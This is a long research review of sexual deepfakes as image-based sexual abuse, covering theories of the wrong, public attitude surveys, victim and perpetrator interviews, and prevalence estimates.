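# Harms to Victims of Sexual Deepfakes: Research and Victim Advocacy

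## Why a fabricated image can be sexual abuse

A sexual deepfake is a nude or sexual image or video of a real person that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) without that person's consent. A Reddit user coined the word "deepfake" in 2017 by combining "deep learning", a branch of AI, with "fake". Researchers treat sexual deepfakes as a form of image-based sexual abuse, which means taking, creating or sharing intimate images of someone without consent, or threatening to share them, whether the images are real or fabricated. The person depicted or threatened is called the victim or, in much of the research literature, the "victim-survivor". AI can also generate sexual images that don't resemble any particular person. Döring and Le (2026) distinguish these purely synthetic images from deepfakes, which always depict an identifiable person.

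People pasted faces onto pornographic photographs before AI, but it took time and some skill. According to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, the first AI versions appeared in 2017, when a user posted imagery on Reddit that put the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornography actors. Face-swapping programs then needed many pictures of a person, so famous people were the easiest targets. Nudify apps need only one ordinary photograph of a clothed person to fabricate a nude image. They require no skill, and some are free.

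Before nudify apps existed, people already disputed whether a fake image wrongs its subject as a real one does. In 2016 a British minister rejected a request to extend the law on intimate images to manipulated ones, writing that such images were distressing but could not do as much harm as a record of real, private sexual events. McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton report the exchange in *Beyond ‘Revenge Porn’* (2017) and disagree with the minister. The minister's view is somewhat persuasive, because nobody photographed the subject undressed and the picture exposes no secret.

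### From "revenge porn" to image-based sexual abuse

The reply to the minister grew out of McGlynn and Rackley's (2017) argument, in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, against the label then in use, "revenge porn". Revenge motivates one sort of perpetrator, the resentful former partner. Others share images for money, for amusement, to gain status among friends, or to control someone. In England and Wales, the word "porn" led some lawmakers, at least at first, to think that an offence should depend on whether the picture was pornographic or whether the perpetrator wanted sexual gratification. The word also suggests that the person in the picture chose to be in it.

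McGlynn and Rackley took the replacement term, "image-based sexual abuse", from an Australian newspaper report of October 2015, used it the next month in evidence to the Scottish Parliament, and then developed it into a concept. They define it as the "non-consensual creation and/or distribution of private sexual images" and count digital manipulation as a way of creating an image, so the concept has included fakes from the beginning.

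For McGlynn and Rackley, whether an image is private depends on the depicted person's choices about who sees what, not on where the picture was taken. With Ruth Houghton, they extend this to fakes made by pasting a photograph from someone's public profile into commercial pornography, though neither source is private. In their view, the public photograph becomes a private image once it is edited in this way, because its subject has lost the freedom to choose how she is presented sexually. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "private" a long way, but most later accounts of the wrong rest on the same idea.

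McGlynn and colleagues also borrow the sociologist Liz Kelly's idea of a continuum, a range of acts that shade into one another and share a basic character. They include voyeurism, upskirting (photographing under someone's clothes), sexual extortion and what they call "sexualised photoshopping", and place the whole range on a longer continuum with other sexual violence. They wanted a broad category because statutes written for one practice kept failing to cover the next. The British government objected that sharing such images involves no sexual contact, intent or gratification. McGlynn and colleagues answered that English law already recognises sexual offences without contact, such as indecent exposure, and that many sexual offences do not require a motive of gratification.

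Three Australian researchers, Nicola Henry, Anastasia Powell and Asher Flynn, turned the idea into something surveys could measure. Henry and Powell had earlier used the term "image-based sexual exploitation", by analogy with child exploitation material, but McGlynn and her co-authors thought "abuse" was closer to what victims experience. *Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'* (Henry, Powell and Flynn, 2017) reported a national survey of "image-based abuse". The definition in *Responding to 'revenge pornography'* (Henry, Flynn and Powell, 2019) covers creating nude or sexual images without consent, distributing them, and threatening to distribute them. Including threats has since become more important, because anyone with a nudify app can now threaten a person who has never posed for a nude photograph. The British and Australian researchers later worked together on a 2020 book, *Image-based Sexual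 Abuse*, which drew on surveys of 6,109 people and interviews with 75 victims in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

Many researchers reject the term "deepfake pornography" on similar grounds. In *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 articles from the psychological and social-science literature, selected from an initial 3,148. They argue that "pornography" implies consensual material made for arousal, and they liken dropping the word to the earlier move from "child pornography" to "child sexual abuse material". Their own term, "deepfake gender-based violence", also has a drawback. It presupposes who is harmed, but women and men in the 2017 Australian survey were equally likely to report some kind of image-based abuse.

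Lazard and colleagues also object to the umbrella terms because researchers who include deepfakes in image-based sexual abuse often ask about them in the same survey question as photoshopped pictures. One American survey of 2,676 young adults, for example, used the phrase "digitally altered images" to cover both. Researchers then cannot work out what share of a population has experienced deepfakes specifically over a stated period. This objection is sound, but their reason for treating deepfakes as a separate category is weaker. They write that an expert can show a photoshopped image to be false, while a deepfake is very hard and sometimes impossible to disprove. However, McGlynn and Rackley wrote in 2017 that it was often impossible to tell that an image had been photoshopped. A victim answering a survey also may not know which software the perpetrator used.

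### Citron's theory of sexual privacy

Calling the images abuse doesn't fully explain why they are wrong. Ireland's Law Reform Commission concluded in 2016 that "revenge porn" and upskirting were breaches of privacy and not sexual offences. McGlynn and her co-authors replied that describing the conduct as a breach of privacy hides its gendered and sexual side. Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar, kept the term "privacy" but tried to make it cover the sexual side.

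In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks argued that consent to share a real intimate image is limited to the context in which it was given. Someone who sends a nude photograph to a partner has agreed that the partner may see it, but not that anyone else may. Citron and Franks wanted a criminal offence because civil suits are expensive, draw fresh attention to the picture and do little to deter a defendant without money. Their argument about consent does not by itself cover deepfakes, because the subject of a deepfake never shared an intimate image with anyone, so there is no original context for the perpetrator to violate.

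*Sexual Privacy* (Citron, 2019) supplied the broader theory. Sexual privacy is people's control over access to, and information about, their bodies, sexuality and intimate lives. Citron argues that autonomy, dignity, intimacy and equality depend on it. It supports autonomy because people work out who they are sexually by deciding what to reveal, when and to whom. Exposing people against their will injures their dignity because it invites others to see them as little more than a body. Couples need sexual privacy for intimacy, since they build trust partly by showing each other what they keep from everyone else. Equality is at stake because women, sexual minorities and people of colour suffer a disproportionate share of the invasions.

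Only part of the harm of a nonconsensual sexual image depends on the image being real. A deepfake reveals nothing about its subject's body, but its maker still gives her a sexual identity she did not choose and exhibits it. Viewers then look at her as a sexual object, with her face and often her name attached. She has lost her say over that portrayal whether or not the body is hers. Fabrication is worse in one respect, because a person's decision never to take a nude photograph does not protect her from a fake one.

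In *The Fight for Privacy* (2022), Citron widened the term to "intimate privacy" and argued that it should be a civil right. Such a right would put duties on the companies that collect intimate data or host intimate images, as well as on the individuals who post them.

The weak point of Citron's theory is still the word "privacy". American law traditionally gives a victim one claim for the publication of true private facts and another, called "false light", for portrayals that mislead. A deepfake openly labelled as fake is neither true nor misleading, so it fits neither claim. Citron can answer that the law defines privacy too narrowly, and she does want to reform it. A sceptic might still say that the interest she describes, in not having other people sexualise you against your will, is something other than privacy. If so, her theory and the account of image-based sexual abuse are closer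 than their different terms suggest.

### A fake labelled as fake

There are at least three ways to explain why a sexual deepfake wrongs its subject. The first is that viewers falsely believe she posed or performed, and her reputation suffers. The second, Citron's, is that she loses control over her sexual image. The third, suggested by the continuum argument, is that she is sexually violated, because making or circulating the image is itself a sexual act against her, as indecent exposure is. Most actual cases involve all three, so only somewhat artificial examples can separate them.

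If a sexual deepfake were wrong only because viewers might believe it was real, labelling it as fake would remove the wrong. Lazard and colleagues describe research by Milena Popova on communities that share sexual deepfakes of celebrities, whose members tag the videos as fake and deliberately keep them within the group. Popova compares the practice to fan fiction. This is about as favourable a case as a defender of labelled fakes could find, and if false belief were the only problem, the members would be doing nothing wrong.

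The other two explanations imply that an image labelled as fake can still be sexual abuse. Strangers have decided how a real woman will appear sexually, without her involvement. Viewers can tell from the label that she did not consent, which hardly excuses the image. Victims also describe feeling exposed and humiliated whether or not viewers believed the image was real, which supports this view.

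Labels may not even protect reputation very well. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins (2023), in *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations*, argue that deepfakes have a high degree of "phenomenal immediacy", meaning that viewers find them hard to doubt. Watching a video feels like seeing the event itself, so viewers may still believe it despite a label. Someone can also crop out the label and repost the file.

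False belief still explains much, including why an employer's reaction can be so damaging and why it matters that a victim may be unable to prove an image false. But it seems to aggravate the wrong more than define it. The explanation also affects which remedy is appropriate. A correction should help if the problem is a false belief, but if the problem is lost control, the victim needs takedown, meaning removal of the image by the website, host or search engine that makes it available.

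### A fake nobody else sees

If someone makes a deepfake of an acquaintance, looks at it alone and deletes it without anyone else ever knowing, the image creates no false beliefs. It is also hard to say what control the acquaintance has lost, since her dealings with other people have not changed. Of the three explanations, only sexual violation readily accounts for why the act is wrong.

*Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma*, by the philosopher Carl Öhman (2020), explains why private deepfakes are a difficult case. Most people think it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without consent, even for private use. Most people also think it is normally permissible to have a private sexual fantasy about someone without consent. Yet if the deepfake stays private, it is hard to name a morally relevant difference between the two, since each is a sexual representation of a real person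 for one person's enjoyment. If there is no such difference, the first two beliefs cannot both be true. The risk of a leak does not resolve the conflict, because the example assumes the deepfake stays private.

Öhman's solution is to judge the private deepfake as part of a social practice. He thinks that in isolation it may well be on a par with the fantasy, but that it differs because it belongs to a technology people use overwhelmingly to degrade women. McGlynn and Rackley similarly argue that image-based sexual abuse causes what they call cultural harm, by helping to sustain a culture in which people disregard sexual consent. Öhman is right about the practice, but his solution is less convincing for the deleted file, which adds almost nothing to any practice. Sexual fantasies also come out of the same unequal society as deepfakes do.

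Story and Jenkins argue that distributing a sexual deepfake is always wrong to some degree, even if other reasons could in principle outweigh the wrong. In their view, it violates the subject's right not to have others tamper with their social identity, which rests on an interest in governing one's own relations with other people. A deepfake that stays with its maker does not enter the subject's social relations, so Story and Jenkins conclude that private creation is worrying but perhaps not wrong in itself. The position is consistent, but it leaves them with little to tell someone who discovers that a colleague has been making such images of her for years and who feels wronged by all of them, including the ones he deleted.

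Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak (2025), in *The 'New Voyeurism'*, argue that creating a sexual deepfake without consent should be a crime whether or not the maker shares it. They compare it to voyeurism. A voyeur who watches through a hidden camera commits an offence even if he keeps the recording to himself and the person he watched never finds out, because the wrong is using someone sexually without her agreement. If that is right for the voyeur, they see no good reason to excuse someone who uses software to make a similar image.

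A serious objection to the comparison with voyeurism is that a voyeur sees the person's actual body, gaining access she had the right to refuse, while the maker of a deepfake sees a body that a program has invented. Without that access, making a deepfake seems much like fantasizing with more advanced tools. The reasoning behind a law against it would also apply to an explicit pencil sketch drawn from memory and kept in a drawer, which most people do not want the police to investigate.

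Defenders of a creation offence make two arguments. The first is that a photorealistic file, unlike a daydream, persists and can reach thousands of people in a moment, through malice, theft or a lost phone. This is true, and it may be enough for legislation, since the law forbids plenty of conduct because of what it risks. But it only justifies the offence by the danger of sharing, and does not show that an image since deleted wronged anyone. The second argument is that the image violates the person's dignity. McGlynn and Rackley, following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, hold that failing to treat someone as an equal does this even if she suffers no distress. That argument covers the deleted image, but it could also apply to some fantasies. A defender could add that a nudify app works on an actual photograph of the person, so the maker has taken something of hers and used it sexually,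 which the fantasist has not. It is doubtful whether that difference is enough to justify a criminal conviction. The risk of sharing seems a stronger basis for an offence than the claim that every private fake is already a violation.

### How the public judges these cases

Philosophers' examples appeal to what "most people" think, and a recent survey tested some of those assumptions. In *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave 7,231 respondents in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States short descriptions of cases. The descriptions varied whether the target was an intimate partner or a celebrity, and whether the maker kept the image for personal use or distributed it. Respondents strongly condemned the conduct overall. They judged deepfakes of partners more unacceptable than deepfakes of celebrities, and images meant for distribution more unacceptable than images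 for personal use. The three researchers belong to an RMIT University project on AI-generated abuse that Google funds and in which Google's Trust & Safety researchers take part.

Respondents judged private use less harshly, roughly as Story and Jenkins would predict. But they still found it unacceptable, which does not support the idea that the public sees a private deepfake as just another fantasy. Many respondents also knew little about the technology and were judging it mainly from the description they were given. Their answers are evidence of what people find intuitive, but they cannot settle whether those intuitions are right.

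The leniency about celebrities is harder to explain. A celebrity has more reputation to lose than most people and as much right to control her body. Respondents may have judged the partner case more harshly because it involved a betrayal of trust, or they may think that famous people give up some of that right. The psychologist Dean Fido told PsyPost (2022) that participants in earlier experiments were also more lenient when the victim was famous or male, and when the maker kept the image for personal gratification. They thought that sharing the image did more harm than keeping it, whether or not the victim was famous. Celebrities have encountered the attitude expressed in the title of *What do you expect? You're part of the internet* (2026), which analyses public statements by eight celebrity women and one non-binary celebrity whom deepfake makers had targeted.

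Public sympathy also depends on whether the maker used a person's face or body. A face swap needs both, and the body usually belongs to a sex worker who agreed to the original film but not to the deepfake. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* describes an experiment in which 321 participants read about victims whose face or body had been used in a deepfake. They rated the conduct as equally criminal in both cases, but their ratings of victim blame and expected harm differed between the two. Viewers rarely recognise the person whose body appears, so her reputation may not be at stake, but she has still lost control over a sexual image of her real body.

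## What victims describe in interviews

Researchers have interviewed far fewer victims of sexual deepfakes than victims of other image-based sexual abuse. A 2020 study of 75 victims dealt almost entirely with real images, and a 2026 study of deepfakes included only 15 victims. The two studies found very similar effects on victims, but it is harder to tell from them whether a fabricated image causes a different kind of harm.

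### Five harms of image-based sexual abuse

*'It's Torture for the Soul'* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) draws on the same 75 interviews as the book *Image-based Sexual Abuse*. Between November 2017 and July 2018, the team interviewed 25 people in each of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recruited mainly through social media and word of mouth. Sixty-seven were women and 51 were under 30. In most cases someone had shared a nude or sexual image without consent. Only "a very small number" of participants described a digitally altered image.

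Earlier research mostly described the harm in medical terms, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and depression. McGlynn and colleagues accept that many victims have these conditions and need treatment, and that a diagnosis can persuade others that the harm is real. But they think a list of symptoms leaves out damage that fits no clinical category, and directs attention to the patient and away from the people who blame or harass her. They looked instead at how the abuse changed participants' lives as a whole, and identified five connected harms.

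The researchers use the term "social rupture" for how the abuse split some participants' lives into a before and an after. It changed how they saw themselves, their bodies and the people around them. Anna (all the names are pseudonyms) changed her hair colour and put on weight so that people would not recognise her. Several women said the worst thing that had happened, or could happen, was their family finding out. The term covers other people's responses as well as the victim's own severe distress. Amara received racist as well as misogynistic abuse over her images, so part of the harm came from prejudices that existed before anyone shared the images.

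"Constancy" means that the abuse has no clear end. Once someone has posted an image, others can view it, copy it and post it again, and each new viewing repeats the abuse. Maya believed that copies would exist for the rest of her life. Anna knew she would find videos of herself if she looked on pornography sites. Even after a site takes down a page, someone may still have the file.

Participants also lived with what the researchers call "existential threat", a dread of what might happen. Whenever Heather received a message, she wondered whether someone was about to tell her that her image was circulating. Others kept searching pornography sites for images of themselves, or studied acquaintances for signs that they had seen any. One woman harmed herself after someone threatened to send out images of her, and at the time of the interview she still did not know whether that person would. This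 harm can occur without publication, which makes it especially relevant to deepfakes.

The remaining two harms, "isolation" and "constrained liberty", concern what participants gave up. Some withdrew from friends and family out of shame, or because friends had turned against them, and many left social media or used it much less. Some women felt unsafe in public, particularly around men. Clara wore extra layers in the street and covered up her daughters too. McGlynn and colleagues draw on Evan Stark's work on domestic abuse, which counts as harm both what the perpetrator does to a victim and what the abuse stops her from doing.

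Participants described much the same harms whether the perpetrator was a partner, a friend or a stranger. The study had too few altered images to show whether the harms differ when the image is real. People who answer an advertisement about image-based abuse may also have suffered more than those who ignore it. McGlynn and colleagues note that not everyone described social rupture, and they warn against treating their five harms as the response every victim should have.

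### Interviews with victims of deepfakes

Asher Flynn and Anastasia Powell, who co-wrote that study, later researched deepfakes with Asia Eaton and Adrian Scott. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 15 Australian victims and 10 perpetrators, held over Zoom in June 2024 and lasting 48 minutes on average. A recruitment company invited people from its database. Thirty-three said they were eligible, and 25 took part. Eleven of the victims were women and four were men.

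*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same interviews to examine what perpetrators did and why. Nine victims said someone had created an image of them, and eight said someone had shared one. Eight had received threats to create an image, and seven had received threats to share one. These numbers overlap because many victims had experienced more than one kind of abuse.

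The psychological harms included anxiety, depression, shame and a loss of self-worth. Poppy learned about her image when a stranger emailed her a link to the website showing it. She felt violated, exposed and betrayed. Stella, whose former partner had sent her fabricated images of herself, became depressed and drank heavily. She also blamed herself and felt that she had taken part in his behaviour, although she had not posed for the images.

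The deepfakes harmed the women's relationships. Kim's perpetrator sent the image to people she knew, and in her small town her mother began receiving messages about it. Kim stopped using social media and became anxious about being in a room with other people. Ashanti had to involve her parents, which affected relationships in the family. Paige had been single for a long time and now wondered why anyone she dated would want a photograph of her. Some women also feared for their physical safety. Ashanti worried that men who believed the images were real would think she was sexually available and pursue her. Kim received threats that someone would come to her workplace and kill her mother.

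These accounts closely resemble the isolation and constrained liberty described in the earlier study. *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence* (Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka, 2026) reports similar experiences from interviews in Mexico with six survivors and six lawyers, activists and academics. One survivor spent a year posting only news of her case, and another blocked about 200 profiles after checking who had viewed her posts. Only two of the six survivors had experienced AI deepfakes, so the interviews mostly confirm the pattern for real images. Google funded the fieldwork and employs one of the authors.

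Taylor described the clearest professional harm. Someone opened an account in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, and posted her own pictures alongside images of her face on another woman's naked body. One of her managers followed the account, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was her side hustle. Kim, who worked with children, feared that a report about the image could damage her position at work and in her community. Ashanti imagined an employer finding the image of her in a background check, perhaps 20 years later. Most of this harm is anticipated, and none of the victims quoted describes losing a job.

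Threats alone could cause lasting anxiety. After Zara turned down a friend who was romantically interested in her, he threatened to make naked pictures of her and tell others she had sent them to him. She described "really bad anxiety" because he could share such an image at any time. Four other victims described extortion by people they had met online. One of these victims, Lincoln, refused to pay, and the extortionist sent a fabricated nude to at least one of Lincoln's friends.

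Someone can threaten to fabricate a sexual image without having a real one, so the victim cannot dismiss the threat by remembering what she has sent to whom. Zara's account suggests that this matters. But Flynn and colleagues do not report how many victims were only threatened, so their interviews cannot show whether a threat does as much harm as a published image.

### Having to prove that an image is fake

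Flynn and colleagues link two of the harms to the images being fake. Victims feared that other people would believe the image, and they felt responsible for proving it false. Emilia found this emotionally hard because nobody else knew the picture of her was fake. Stella did not want to explain herself to a male police officer, and could not see how the police would prove that the woman in the images was someone else. Zara expected it to be her word against the perpetrator's.

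Perpetrators can exploit this difficulty. Stella's former partner told her that the images were of her and that nobody else would know whether they were. The researchers call this gaslighting, or manipulating someone into doubting their own perception. Stella remained certain that the images were not of her, so he may have done less to make her doubt herself than to convince her that other people would not believe her.

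Victims of real images also meet disbelief, but they do not usually have to prove that the body in the picture belongs to someone else. A deepfake victim might do this by finding the original photograph that the perpetrator altered, if she recognises it. Otherwise the most direct evidence is a comparison with her actual body, which would mean exposing it when the deepfake had not.

Reddit discussions offer some independent support. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, coded 134 posts by victims, perpetrators and bystanders, and read seven of the discussions closely. In one, a man asked how to help his cousin, whom scammers were blackmailing with fabricated sexual videos. Some commenters suspected that the videos were real and that the cousin was using AI as a cover story. One asked why he would panic if they were fake, treating the distress one would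 expect from a blackmail victim as evidence against him. This is a single discussion, and Le and Döring did not screen for invented posts, but it shows how people can disbelieve a victim who truthfully says that a video is fake.

In another of the seven discussions, a woman had found out that her partner was secretly making sexual images of her with nudify sites. She described shock, betrayal and physical distress, and did not know whether to leave him. Her account was about what he had done, and her distress did not depend on anyone believing the images were real. In half of the 134 posts, the perpetrator was a current or former friend or acquaintance, and Le and Döring thought the harm was especially severe when it came from someone close.

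### How perpetrators and victims minimise the harm

All 10 perpetrators in the Australian interviews had both created and shared images. They mentioned curiosity about the technology, revenge, and the approval of friends. In their 2025 paper, Flynn and colleagues interpret the perpetrators' excuses using "techniques of neutralization", a criminological term for the ways people justify conduct they know others condemn. These techniques include denying that anyone was harmed and blaming the victim.

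The most common excuse was that the image was a joke. Malik could see that a deepfake might compromise someone, but thought his own was fine and "quite funny". Idris said images were harmful when they were realistic and made with malice, but harmless when they were clearly a joke. He had made his to tease a male friend for "acting a bit gay". Jesse referred to his images of a former partner, who was also his employee, as "art". He had circulated them in workplace WhatsApp groups and in a group that included her adult daughter.

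Deon, a perpetrator, blamed the woman whose OnlyFans images up to 20 members of his online group edited and shared. The group considered her "fair game" because she had posted the images herself. Another perpetrator, Louis, said his friends treated real images of women as trophies but admired his deepfakes for the skill involved. With both kinds of image, his friends focused on him and gave the woman hardly any attention.

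These explanations came after the fact, and people may give an interviewer a more comfortable motive than their real one. But they fit with victims' reports that few people around them treated the abuse as serious. Three victims tried to report it to the police, who took no action. The police advised Kim to change her phone number and told Talia to delete the photo. None of the perpetrators had faced legal sanctions.

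Some victims minimised the harm. Emilia called what happened to her a stupid joke that had gone too far. Talia found it hard to think of the perpetrator as a bad person because he had never hit her. Flynn and colleagues suggest that victims may do this to reduce stress and keep some sense of control. Ashanti pointed out that nobody had physically harmed her, yet she also described anxiety, thoughts of inadequacy and a fear that men would come after her. Victims who play down the abuse may therefore still have suffered a good deal, and researchers who ask only how serious it was could miss this.

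### Whose harm other people recognise

In November 2024, Eaton, Scott and colleagues tested whether people react the same way to any victim, which matters if a victim expects others to doubt or dismiss her. *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* reports their study of 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant saw one AI-generated nude image of a fictitious woman or man who was Black, East Asian or white. Participants imagined that someone had used an app to undress a clothed photograph from social media and had then shared the result. They rated blame, responsibility and harm on scales from 1 to 5.

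Participants thought women suffered slightly more than men. On average, they rated the harm of creating an image at 4.17 for female victims and 4.04 for male victims, and the gap was similar for sharing. The participant's own gender made a larger difference. Men rated the harm of creation at 3.98 on average, and women at 4.23. That result gives some support to Stella's reluctance to explain herself to a male officer, although men's average rating was still high.

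Race had no overall effect on perceived harm. Only American participants judged Black women differently, and only when rating the harm of creating the image. They rated that harm at 3.78 for a Black woman, 4.05 for an East Asian woman and 4.11 for a white woman. Eaton and colleagues had predicted this difference before collecting the data, so it is less likely to be due to chance. They had also predicted that Americans would see less harm to Black women from sharing the image and would blame them more, but they found neither. Flynn and colleagues summarise the experiment in their 2026 paper but do not mention that the result came only from the United States.

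The effects were small, and each participant judged an invented stranger. A friend, employer or police officer who knows the victim may react differently. The experiment still helps in interpreting the interviews, because isolation depends partly on other people's reactions. Two people with similar images could receive different amounts of sympathy for reasons unrelated to the image.

### Whether fabrication adds a distinct harm

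Flynn and colleagues conclude that deepfakes cause harms beyond those of other image-based sexual abuse, but their interviews support a narrower conclusion. Most of what the victims described, including shame, withdrawal and fear that an image will resurface, also appears in the interviews about real images. The researchers list seven distinctive features of deepfakes, but several concern how easily people can make the images or how platforms might respond. Easy tools probably lead to more victims and more images of each one, but this does not show that victims suffer in a different way.

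Having to prove that the image is fake is the best candidate for a distinct harm, because a victim whose real image has circulated does not face this burden. But it seems to come from fabrication in general more than from AI, since a convincing photoshopped picture would create the same problem.

Arora and colleagues suggest that fabrication can also reduce self-blame and make victims more willing to report, because nobody can accuse them of having taken or sent the picture. A lawyer told them that families often blame survivors for taking or sending intimate pictures. The argument is plausible, but the study included only two deepfake survivors, so there is little evidence for it, and Stella blamed herself anyway. Other people can also blame victims for posting ordinary photographs. When one Mexican survivor sought help, the public prosecutor's office advised her to stop posting pictures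 of her body and to show only her face, even though a picture of her face is enough for a face-swapping program.

The fifteen interviews show that some victims have to prove the images are fake, and how this burden arises, but not how common it is. They also cannot show whether victims of deepfakes suffer more or less overall than victims of real images, because Flynn and colleagues did not put the same questions to both groups and relied on published research about real images instead. The researchers did not measure depression, anxiety or trauma with clinical scales, so a participant who said she was depressed was not necessarily reporting a diagnosis. They interviewed each participant only once, so they could not determine how long the effects last.

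Recruiting from a company's panel reaches people who have never contacted a support service or joined a campaign, but the worst affected may have declined to talk about the abuse. Every victim quoted in the 2026 paper is a woman, so the paper offers little on how the four men experienced it. The definition of a deepfake also included real sexual images that someone had altered, as Deon's group did, and for those images the line between real and fake is not very clear.

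The interviews also predate current tools. By 2026 people were using chatbots such as Grok to undress women in photographs, and fabricated images have become easier to produce. More realistic images would presumably be harder for victims to prove fake. People who know how easy fabrication is may be more willing to believe a victim's denial, but they may also be more likely to suspect, as the Reddit commenters did, that someone who blames AI is hiding a real video.

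## How many people are affected

In a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, 7% reported AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18. Nicola Henry led the study at RMIT University in Melbourne, and the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* published it in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), the 7% includes threats as well as images made or shared. Men reported this abuse more often than women (10.2% compared with 3.8%).

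Almost 87% of the victims in the RMIT survey reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. This figure includes anyone who reported a single effect, however small, so it doesn't show how many people suffered badly. Women reported more negative reactions and effects than men, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (Döring and Le, 2026) suggests this is because a fabricated sexual image exposes a woman to slut-shaming and ostracism that "have no equivalent for male targets". That claim is probably too strong. Men made up roughly 70% of the survey's victims, so even if every woman reported an effect, at least about four in five men did too.

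Google paid for this study and for the survey of public attitudes from the same RMIT University project. It has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells image generators and runs the search engine through which people find much of this material. It isn't obvious which way that interest would bias the results, and Henry has used them to argue that technology companies should do more to prevent the abuse.

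The study uses the same international dataset as earlier papers, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026). Hedrih's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (2026) describes the methods of one of those papers, which was about perpetrators. The market research company Sago recruited about 2,400 respondents in each country from its online panels. Panel members volunteer to take surveys, so they are not a random sample of the population.

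The overall figures may also describe the United States more than the other two countries. In the perpetrator paper, 6.1% of British, 3.5% of Australian and 2.6% of American respondents admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share such images. The simple average of these rates is 4.1%, but the paper's overall figure is 3.2%, which matches an average weighted by each country's population. If the researchers combined the victims' answers in the same way, the 7% victimization rate mostly reflects the American rate. The Australian victimization rate was 7.7%.

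### Why earlier surveys found 14.1% and 2.2%

Asher Flynn and three colleagues published a much higher figure in 2022, from a 2019 survey of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Of the respondents, 14.1% said they had experienced abuse involving deepfakes or other digitally altered images. 11.3% said someone had created such an image of them, 10.4% said someone had distributed one, and 10.1% said someone had threatened to distribute one. These last three figures total 31.8%, so victims reported more than two of the three kinds of abuse on average.

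*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) found that 2.2% of respondents in ten countries were victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites the study, gives the sample size as over 16,000.

Definitions probably explain much of the difference. The 2019 survey counted any digital alteration, including photoshopping, at a time when making a convincing deepfake still took some skill. Besides the 3.2% who had used AI, the perpetrator paper found 1.4% who had created, shared or threatened to share altered images made without AI, and 0.5% who were unsure. If these groups don't overlap, counting every kind of alteration would raise the figure to 5.1%.

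Umbach and colleagues reported in 2025 that 22.6% of adults across ten countries had experienced image-based sexual abuse, the wider category that includes deepfakes. This was about ten times their figure for synthetic images. In the three-country survey from 2019, 37.7% of respondents had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse since the age of 16 (Powell, Scott and colleagues, *A Multi-Country Study of Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, 2024). The 14.1% who reported altered images would then be more than a third of all victims. Deepfakes are unlikely to have been that common in 2019, which suggests that people were mostly reporting simpler edits.

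Survey results also depend on the period covered and who is sampled. A question about experiences since age 16 includes two teenage years that a question about experiences since 18 leaves out. Younger adults report more abuse, so a survey that stops at age 64 should find a higher rate than one that includes people 65 and over. A sample from ten countries also differs from a sample from three, especially when researchers chose the three partly because people there often visit deepfake pornography sites.

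The three figures do not form a trend, although they were published in the order 14.1%, 2.2% and 7%. When a survey asks whether something has ever happened since a given age, a victim's answer stays yes for life, so the share in any one population can fall only slowly, as older victims die and young adults take their place. A drop of 12 percentage points within a few years must come from differences between the surveys. The later rise might be partly real, because the tools have become much easier to use, but nobody can separate a real increase from the effects of surveying different countries and asking different questions. The 7% figure is also older than its publication date suggests, because Hedrih was already reporting results from the same dataset in May 2026.

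### Hidden victims and false answers

Henry told The Queenslander that the true scale may be greater than the survey found, because some victims never learn that an image of them exists. But people can wrongly answer yes if they misread the question, click carelessly or count a harmless edited photograph. Henry and colleagues found that respondents knew little about the technology, which makes such mistakes more likely.

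A survey's result doesn't show how many victims answer no because they don't know they are victims, or how many other people wrongly answer yes. Suppose 5% of 1,000 people surveyed are victims and all of them know it, so 50 people correctly answer yes. If 2% of the other 950 wrongly answer yes, that adds 19 people, and the survey finds a rate of 6.9%.

If instead 10% of the 1,000 respondents are victims but half of them don't know it, 50 people again knowingly answer yes. The other 950 now include 50 unaware victims. If 2% of these 950 answer yes by mistake, that again adds 19 people, one of whom is in fact a victim. The survey result is still 6.9%, although there are twice as many victims.

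False answers distort survey estimates most when the experience being measured is rare, because nearly every respondent could then falsely report it. If 2% of unaffected respondents wrongly said they had been affected, that alone would account for almost all of Umbach and colleagues' 2.2%.

Researchers can estimate the error by asking about something that never happened. Sippy and colleagues asked 1,403 British adults about political deepfakes, including several that didn't exist, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. They subtracted the share who claimed to have seen the invented ones from the share who recalled the real ones. A survey of victims could use a similar check, perhaps by asking about abuse with a program that doesn't exist.

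### An audit of European parliamentarians

Searching for the images avoids relying on anyone's memory. For the policy brief *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for 5,872 sitting members of the lower or only houses of the European Union's 27 national parliaments. He found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, or about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. After adjusting for age, migration background, seniority, political leaning and national law, he estimated that women's odds were 33 times men's.

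Shultz ran the searches between 16 and 20 July. He listed 160 websites known to host deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or inappropriate candid pictures of women in public life, and used Google's search tools to look for each member's name on them. Thirty-six of the sites produced results. He did not download any images.

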